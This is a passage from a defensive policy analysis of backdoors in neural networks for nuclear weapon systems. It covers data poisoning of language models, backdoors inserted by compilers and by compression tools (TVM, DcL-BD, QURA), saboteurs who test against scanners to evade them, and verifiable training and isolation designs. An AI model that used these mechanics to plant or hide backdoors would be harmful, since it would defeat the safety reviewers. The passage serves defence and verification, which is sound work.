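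The false-alarm rate hardly affects these figures, but it greatly affects how likely an alarm is to be genuine. If 1% of clean networks set off the scanner and one network in 1,000 is sabotaged, only about one alarm in 12 is genuine. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%.

A second scanner would lower the odds again by the same factor if its misses were unrelated to the first one's. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. But two scanners that both depend on the trigger being a fixed phrase will probably miss the same backdoors.

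### A saboteur who has the scanner

The 12.2% miss rate is an average over 41 backdoors that researchers planted to test the scanner, but the calculation treats it as the same for any backdoor. A saboteur with a copy of the scanner can check a network before delivering it and withhold it if the scanner flags it. Every sabotaged network this saboteur delivers will pass, so the miss rate is 100% and a clean scan does not change the odds of sabotage. If half of all saboteurs had a copy, the chance of sabotage after a clean scan would be about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 8,200.

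Improving the scanner isn't enough if the saboteur can also run the improved version and see the result in advance. TrojAI's testers faced a similar problem with the teams building detectors. A team could submit a detector about twice a day and use the scores to fit it to the test networks. The testers kept another set of networks in reserve to check for this, and found no sign of it in the results they examined.

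The Air Force's rule that reviewers may not share their methods with the developer would help here. Reviewers could also require the supplier to hand over the final weights before the reviewers choose their scanners, much as they can choose the second compiler in double-compiling after any attack has taken place. A published scanner such as Microsoft's can still catch a careless saboteur, or one who planted the backdoor before the scanner existed. To catch other saboteurs, reviewers would need at least one good method that they have kept secret, and they would have to measure its miss rate on networks they had sabotaged themselves.

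### Backdoors with a proof behind them

The scanners find traces that ordinary training leaves, such as memorized examples, triggers that work even when only roughly right, or unusual weights. The proofs of undetectability concern backdoors constructed to leave no usable trace. For example, an almost correct input does not activate the signature backdoor.

If a backdoor is undetectable even to inspectors with the weights, any efficient scanner will pass backdoored networks almost exactly as often as clean ones, so a clean scan leaves the odds of a backdoor practically unchanged. High scores in TrojAI don't contradict this, because its testers did not cover such backdoors. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors as a subject for future research.

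Choudhary and colleagues tested three scanners on a backdoor of this kind. The scanners did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy equivalent to 56%. If such a detector missed 44% of the sabotaged networks and wrongly flagged 44% of the others, a clean result would lower a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage to about 1 in 1,270.

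## Experiments on training data, retraining and network compilers

Reviewers who can't find a backdoor in finished weights can check how the developer produced them. Rebuilding a network independently would mean repeating the training and then the conversion of the weights into a program for the weapon's processor.

### What goes into a network

A compiled program depends on its source code and the tools that build it. A trained network depends on:

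- the training examples and the order in which the training program uses them
- the training program, including the formula for the loss and the layout of the layers
- the random numbers that set the starting weights
- any network that somebody else trained and the developer then adapted
- the software that compresses the finished network or converts it for a particular chip

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) catalogues attacks on this process. One changed only the order of clean training examples, and its triggers worked 45% of the time on average. Another changed only the loss formula. A third changed the network's layout in a way that resisted retraining, although the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the network gave. Programmers write the loss formula and the layout as code, so reviewers can read both. The training examples are harder to review because there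 may be too many to read.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Earlier researchers had assumed that a saboteur must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

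They trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

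The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

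An automatic filter could easily find gibberish, but the researchers saw the same pattern with less obvious behaviour. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they adapted a finished model so that the trigger made it answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples needed for this changed little when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

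These experiments covered only simple behaviours in language models, so 250 documents is not an estimate for a network that reads camera images. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a model into a product. A weapon developer would probably not train a network on text from the public internet, but might adapt one that somebody else had trained on such text.

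### Retraining on the same data

Retraining on poisoned data reproduces the sabotage, just as recompiling sabotaged source code does. The 72 models are direct evidence of this for retraining. The researchers trained each combination three times with different random seeds, and every model trained on at least 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor.

The same problem arises if reviewers repeat only the developer's own training and start from the same borrowed network. More training on clean data may weaken an inherited backdoor. The German backdoor slowly faded when Souly and colleagues continued training without poisoned text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that further training can leave a signature backdoor intact. Reviewers therefore also need the borrowed network's data and training program, unless the developer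 trains from scratch.

Retraining works against the cosine backdoor, even if reviewers don't know the backdoor exists, because the backdoor depends on rigged random numbers. If reviewers run the same training program with their own random numbers, the saboteur's secret key no longer reliably reverses the network's answer.

If reviewers retrain the network, the new weights will differ from the delivered ones even if the developer was honest, so comparing the two files can't reveal sabotage. Reviewers could put their own network into service instead of the developer's. Or they could fix the random numbers before training by choosing a seed, a short number from which a standard procedure calculates all the random numbers. They would choose it only after the developer hands over the data and program, because a saboteur who knew the seed could tailor the data to it. Both sides would then train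 from that seed and compare the results.

### Getting identical weights

Two runs with the same data, program and seed still usually give slightly different weights, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can therefore change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that forces every chip to add in the same order.

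In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used the library to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can check. They had to make chips from different manufacturers treat numbers very close to zero the same way, and they derived the order of the documents from the seed. They published the data, the program and a copy of the weights from every hundredth training step. An auditor can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit with the original. The researchers hope that many volunteers will share this work, but a government could repeat every step itself.

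This replay is the closest anyone has yet come to independently rebuilding a network. It would expose a trainer who had secretly added documents or edited the weights, but if the declared data contained 250 poisoned documents, the replay would still match perfectly.

The training program can also hide sabotage that a replay would reproduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a trainer could encode finished weights in the training data and have the program copy them into the network. To prevent this, reviewers could divide the program into functions that can't interfere with one another, and replace the part that calculates the weight changes with a version they trust.

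### The cost of proving how a network was trained

Fixing the order of every sum makes training much slower. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that the order of a sum doesn't matter if nothing gets rounded. A machine that kept four digits would give 100.8 for both sums above. The method checks which of the chip's sums are certain to be exact, and calculates the others exactly, which is slower. In tests of 200 training steps, chips from AMD and NVIDIA produced identical weights.

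In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer record fingerprints of the data and weights at every step, while a separate program replays a random 1% of the steps. They report that this almost always detects undeclared data when there is enough of it to plant a backdoor. Detection is less likely if the saboteur packs the data into fewer steps. If each step has a 1% chance of replay, the check has a 92% chance of catching documents spread over 250 steps, but only a 22% chance if they are packed into 25. Souly and colleagues found that tightly packed poison works less well, so the saboteur would need more of it. Reviewers of a weapon should still replay every step. A faster version of the method uses a recording program that is obfuscated to stop the trainer from forging its records, and reviewers might object to running obfuscated code.

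If a rebuild doesn't match exactly, someone must decide whether the difference is innocent. *SciCheck* (2026) does this for small networks by training a reference network and comparing the submitted run with it.

A trainer can also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data or weights, that it carried out a stated calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapting a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes. If proving took a thousand times as long as training, a one-day run would take almost three years to prove.

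| Method | What it checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step, bit for bit, on several kinds of chip | Training takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| Rhyner and colleagues | The same, in short tests on two makers' chips | Training takes 12% to 61% longer with larger inputs |
| Liu and Sharma | A random 1% of steps | Training takes up to 19% longer |
| *SciCheck* | Whether a small training run is genuine | Checking takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining |
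| Zero-knowledge proofs | Individual steps, without revealing the data | About 1,000 times the training itself |

Nuclear reviewers can get security clearances, so they don't need a proof that hides the data from them. Replaying the training exactly would take less computation and would also let them study the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a much faster proof, but Xia and colleagues explain that it certifies only how well the finished model performs on inputs the auditor chooses. A model with a dormant backdoor would pass unless one of those inputs contained the trigger.

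### A sabotaged network compiler

After a neural network is trained, a network compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues sabotaged TVM, a widely used network compiler, so that it adds a test for a trigger to every program it produces. If the input contains the trigger, the program outputs the attacker's answer instead of the network's.

For images, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which certain colour values differ by a single shade. The pattern is 300 bits long, so nobody will find it by trying inputs. In the researchers' tests, the trigger worked every time and the backdoor never changed the answer for an ordinary image. The training data and weights were clean, so examining them would not have revealed the backdoor. Retraining would not remove it, because the compiler would add it again.

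The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* calls this attack the modern analogue of Thompson's compiler attack. In both, the compiler adds the sabotage, so reviewers who inspect its input find nothing wrong, and rebuilding with the same compiler reproduces the sabotaged output exactly. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the altered TVM does not copy its sabotage into new versions of itself. The researchers changed a function in TVM's source code, where a careful reader could find the change. To keep the source clean, a saboteur would have to tamper with the finished copy of TVM or with a tool that builds it.

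The network version is easier in another respect, because the saboteur doesn't need to have seen the weapon's network. Thompson's code had to recognize particular lines of the login program, while the sabotaged TVM only has to locate a network's input and output.

TVM is ordinary software, so reviewers can rebuild it from source they have read, and use double-compiling to check the compilers involved. They can also examine its output. In one disassembled program, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line section, including comparisons absent from the original network. Clifford and colleagues thought people would find such code only if they knew what to look for, and advised users of safety-critical networks to reject precompiled networks and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

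### A backdoor that needs an honest compiler

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, used an unmodified compiler. Network compilers save time by combining calculations. For example, a compiler might replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer may round their results differently. In the researchers' first tests, compiling changed networks' outputs by less than about a millionth and never changed the predicted label.

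Their attack, DcL-BD, uses this tiny difference to switch on the sabotage. Suppose a unit calculates max(0, t − 5), and the trigger makes t equal 4.9999999 before compilation and 5.0000001 afterwards. The unit outputs 0 in the original network and 0.0000001 in the compiled one. The saboteur trains the later layers to give the wrong label whenever that unit outputs more than 0.

Across six image networks, three compilers and two kinds of processor, the backdoor's trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and at least 96% of the time afterwards. Four published detectors rated the uncompiled networks about the same as clean ones. When the researchers aimed the attack at one compiler on one type of processor, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time in that setting and no better than chance in the five others they tried. Further training before compilation weakened the backdoor in three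 networks but did not remove it.

Double-compiling would not detect this attack, because the compiler works as its developers intended. The closest precedent, a 2015 backdoor in sudo, relied on a compiler bug. Developers can fix a bug once they know about it, but the rounding used here is a normal part of the arithmetic. The attack also raises a concern about checks such as *OVIG* (2026), which verifies training but tolerates small numerical differences, because a difference too small to affect any ordinary answer can be enough to switch on a backdoor.

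Reviewers therefore need to scan the compiled network, but that is harder, because compilers normally remove the functions that trigger reconstruction needs.

The researchers also compiled 100 popular networks they had no reason to suspect of sabotage. In 31 of them, they found patterns that usually changed the label after compilation. They had searched for inputs on which the two leading labels were almost tied, so the result is weaker evidence of danger than the planted backdoors. But it shows that a difference between the original and compiled networks is not proof of sabotage.

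### Backdoors that appear after compression

Developers often compress a network by rounding its weights from 32 bits to 8 or 4. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier attack in which a backdoor was dormant at 32 bits but worked more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that compressing a language model can cause harmful behaviour without any trigger in the input. Yet *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) points out that most tests of backdoor defences use uncompressed networks.

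In those attacks, the saboteur prepares the network and an uncompromised tool compresses it. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sabotaged the compression tool instead. If the compressed format allows only steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 can be rounded to 0.3 or 0.4. Their tool, QURA, chooses the rounding direction for selected weights so that together they form a backdoor. This is closer to Thompson's attack, since the network is clean until a sabotaged tool processes it. Reviewers could catch it by requiring a fixed rounding rule, compressing the network again with their own tool and comparing the files.

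It would be safer still to review the compressed network itself and require it to calculate with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the space available. If the rules also fixed any rounding between layers, an honest compiler could not change the network's answers, and DcL-BD would have no such changes to exploit. Reviewers could then treat any mismatch between the reviewed network and the compiled program as a fault.

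### Software and network rebuilds compared

| Step for software | What it would catch | Counterpart for a network | What that would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source | Visible hidden functions | Read the training program and examine the data | A malicious loss formula or layout, but probably not a few well-disguised examples |
| Recompile and compare bit for bit | Changes made on the build machine | Replay all the training from an agreed seed and compare | Undeclared data, edited weights and rigged random numbers, but not poison in the declared data |
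| Trace ready-made object code to its source | Code like the xz backdoor | Replay the training of any borrowed network | Undeclared changes to that network, but not poison in its declared data |
| Double-compile the compiler | Sabotage that is only in the compiler's object code | Do the same for the tools that build the network compiler, then rebuild it from reviewed source | A sabotaged copy of TVM, but not DcL-BD |
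| Compare the meaning of the object code with the source | Compiler defects and added code | Compress again, then compare the compiled program with the reviewed network | QURA and the sabotaged TVM, and also DcL-BD if the arithmetic is exact |

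## Keeping a component that cannot be cleared away from launch functions

Reviewers could replay every step of a network's training, get a perfect match, and still miss a backdoor that came from the declared data. If they can't rule out a backdoor, they can require the weapon system to be designed so that triggering one would achieve nothing. The Air Force's software manual already describes most of what such a design needs, although its rules are about ordinary code.

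### Signals that a component can't read

Under the manual, the Department of the Air Force exempts a converter from cross-checking if it handles the prearm message only in encrypted form and the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid. The receiver should also be able to verify who sent it. The exemption depends on the receiver because a sabotaged converter might record the message and send it again later. The receiver can reject a repeat if, for example, every message carries a number that goes up by one.

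The converter could also fail to pass on a message. If it blocks a launch command, the weapon does nothing, so the department treats this as a reliability problem and not generally a safety problem. Blocking a safing command is a safety problem, and encryption doesn't help, because the receiver can't verify a message that never arrives.

One of the manual's example designs would help. It puts a small device between the main processor and the functions that ready the weapon, and the device turns those functions off if it receives no "keep alive" message for a set time. In the manual, this design is a remedy for unreliable software. To work against a saboteur, the messages would also have to be impossible to forge or repeat, or the converter could keep sending them itself. With that protection, a converter that blocked all traffic before launch would make the weapon safe.

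### Separate memory and one-way links

A program that shares unprotected memory with nuclear-critical software needs a cross-check. Developers can avoid this by running the two on different single-core processors, or by using an operating system that gives each program its own partition of memory. With partitions, the processor checks every attempt to read or write memory and stops a program that reaches outside its partition. Operating systems that follow the ARINC 653 standard also divide the processor's time, so that one program can't delay another by keeping the processor busy.

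Separate processors would be the better choice for a network that reviewers can't clear. Partitions rely on the operating system, and developers may not have had to analyze its source code. Different cores of one chip are not separate enough by themselves, because they generally share memory and cache, the small, fast store where a chip keeps recently used data.

The two programs may still need to exchange data. A 2022 attachment to the manual covers this for software under "continuous delivery", in which developers release frequent updates after automated tests. The Department of the Air Force bans the practice for nuclear-critical software but may allow it for other software on the same weapon system, under these conditions:

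- Nuclear-critical software may send status information out, but must not process any input from the frequently updated software.
- The information travels over a physically one-way connection. An optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other would be an example.
- The nuclear-critical software sends the information automatically. If the other program could ask for it, the request would itself be an input that a saboteur could exploit.
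- The other program has no means of decrypting critical signals.

These conditions would also suit a neural network. Reviewers can't certify each version of software that changes every week, so they check that no version could affect the nuclear-critical software. They could do the same for a network whose weights they can't interpret, and a proof that its backdoor is undetectable would then matter much less.

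Isolation works only if engineers know every connection in the system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, telling Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. But he said he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well, because people had built it 50 years earlier through different pathways and structures. In such a system, a forgotten connection could bypass a one-way link.

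### Two human affirmations

The manual also allows software to issue the final command to launch or release a weapon only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. Prearming the weapon and then either authorizing its use or commanding its release would count. An authorization code entered before the mission starts does not count as one of the two.

Withdrawing consent takes only one action. The manual also advises against any design in which a step goes ahead unless somebody objects, such as one that prearms a weapon unless the operator turns a switch.

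This rule doesn't require the two affirmations to come from different people. For ground-launched missiles, a memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2023) adds that no single operator can be able to send the authorization and launch command. The memorandum was due to lapse after a year unless the Air Force wrote the changes into the weapon system design manual.

However, once people have given both affirmations, software may issue the final command automatically. The condition that triggers this command determines when and where the weapon is used.

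### One network in three places

Suppose a bomber has a camera and a neural network that outputs "match" when the ground below looks like the planned target. A saboteur has trained the network to also output "match" for a certain pattern of painted roofs. The crew has prearmed the bomb and authorized its use during the mission.

In the first design, the network is inside the signal path, and the release program drops the bomb when the network outputs "match". Anyone who can paint the pattern on roofs along the bomber's route can choose where the bomb falls. Both affirmations are genuine, but the crew gave them before the pattern came into view. The crew could still cancel the release with one action if they noticed in time, and a separate check of the aircraft's position could limit the error to places near the target.

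In the second design, a crew member commands the release and the network can only veto it. The painted roofs achieve little here, because a false "match" leaves the decision with the crew member. A backdoor that produced a false "no match" would be more useful to an enemy, who could paint the pattern around its own bases. Under the manual, navigation information that can only stop a critical signal doesn't need even the lighter review, unless the system also uses it to validate the target's location. That is reasonable if the only concern is unauthorized use, but the weapon also has to work when the President authorizes it.

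In the third design, the network is outside the path. It runs on its own computer with its own camera and shows its answer on a separate screen. A one-way link sends the weapon's state to the network, which has no connection back.

| Place of the network | False "match" | False "no match" | Sabotage in the program that runs the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, decides when to release | Drops the bomb in the wrong place | Prevents an authorized release | Could forge or block critical signals if it shares memory with the release program |
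| Inside, can only veto | Removes the veto | Prevents an authorized release | The same |
| Outside, behind a one-way link | Shows the crew a false confirmation | Gives the crew a false reason for doubt | Could show the crew anything, but could not reach the release program |

The last column is separate because a backdoor in the weights can change only the network's answers, while a sabotaged network compiler can add its own instructions. Only separate memory or a separate processor would confine those instructions.

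The one-way link can help a saboteur if it sends the weapon's state to the network's computer, because "prearmed" could then be the trigger. The network would give correct answers in every test that didn't involve a prearmed weapon, and false ones on a real mission. Designers should therefore send the computer only the information it needs for its task.

### The crew as the missing connection

Even in the third design, no one-way link can stop the network from affecting the release program through the crew, who read the network's screen and then operate the controls.

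The Air Force manual treats targeting data as a critical signal once it is in the weapon system, and a component that carries it within the aircraft gets at least the lighter review. But the Air Force exempts the mission planning software that helps people prepare the data, because an operator then enters the data.

This makes sense when the operator can check the data against another source. If an order gives the target's coordinates and the planning software shows different ones, a careful operator will notice. Certifying every program that anyone consults before a mission would also take an enormous amount of work and leave less time for reviewing the software that can send a critical signal.

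The argument is much weaker if a network has searched thousands of satellite images for a mobile missile launcher and supplied the coordinates. The operator can check that they typed the digits correctly, but not that the launcher is there. Entering the coordinates still shows that an authorized person intended to strike that place, but they might not have chosen it without the false advice, and a saboteur who controlled the advice would in effect have picked the target.

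A second person's confirmation adds little if both people rely on the same screen. Showing them the original image beside the network's answer would help if they can recognize a launcher and have time to look. A report from a different kind of sensor, which the network has not processed, would help more.

The exemption should therefore depend on whether the operator can check the advice. Where they can't, the official trace of the critical signal should begin with the network instead of the operator's keystrokes. The network would then be treated like one inside the signal path, and the Air Force would have to reject it or provide an independent source.

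### Advice about an incoming attack

The same problem is larger in early warning, where advice could influence whether a president orders a launch at all. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes some ways AI could improve missile warning. American warning systems are already partly automated, but people still interpret the sensor data. AI could combine satellite and radar data faster than analysts can, compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, or detect that a faulty sensor had caused an alarm. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile.

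These benefits matter because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But an enemy that had planted a backdoor in such software would be unusually well placed to trigger it, because the enemy controls how its own missiles fly. A particular flight path could make the software discard their tracks as false. An attacker who wanted to provoke a launch could instead use a harmless rocket to trigger a false warning. Both attacks could work even if the software had no connection to a weapon.

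Agahi writes about error rather than sabotage. She argues that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat, and that officials may rely on it too much. She cites an example from conventional war, the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, to show the danger of using AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. A saboteur who planted a hidden function would exploit the same weakness and could also choose when to do so.

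Checking also takes time. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI might select conventional targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Officials would also have very little time during a suspected nuclear attack, so an independent source is useful only if they can consult it before they have to decide.

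Strategic Command's performance measures would not reveal this kind of influence. Hayes analysed a 2020 instruction that tells the military services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time. The measurement starts when the message is transmitted and ends when the weapon is released. Some standards are strict. One set of radio links from aircraft to missile sites gets the top grade at 99% connectivity and the lowest below 96%. But a separate calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes that the order was valid and correctly issued. A force could score perfectly on every measure while carrying out an order based on a false warning. Hayes adds that any updated methods for assessing AI in nuclear command remain opaque.

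### American and Chinese commitments

At a White House summit in September 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

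Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would be a major military operation. They are also one official's spoken account, not the text of an agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the commitment will work.

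As Bessent described it, the commitment would rule out the first bomber design only if the crew's earlier affirmations did not count as human involvement. It would certainly allow an officer to enter coordinates from a network the officer could not check. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be a rule against basing a launch decision only on information processed by a network that reviewers could not clear. Each country could adopt this rule for its own forces, but neither could easily confirm that the other was following it without seeing inside the other's warning system.
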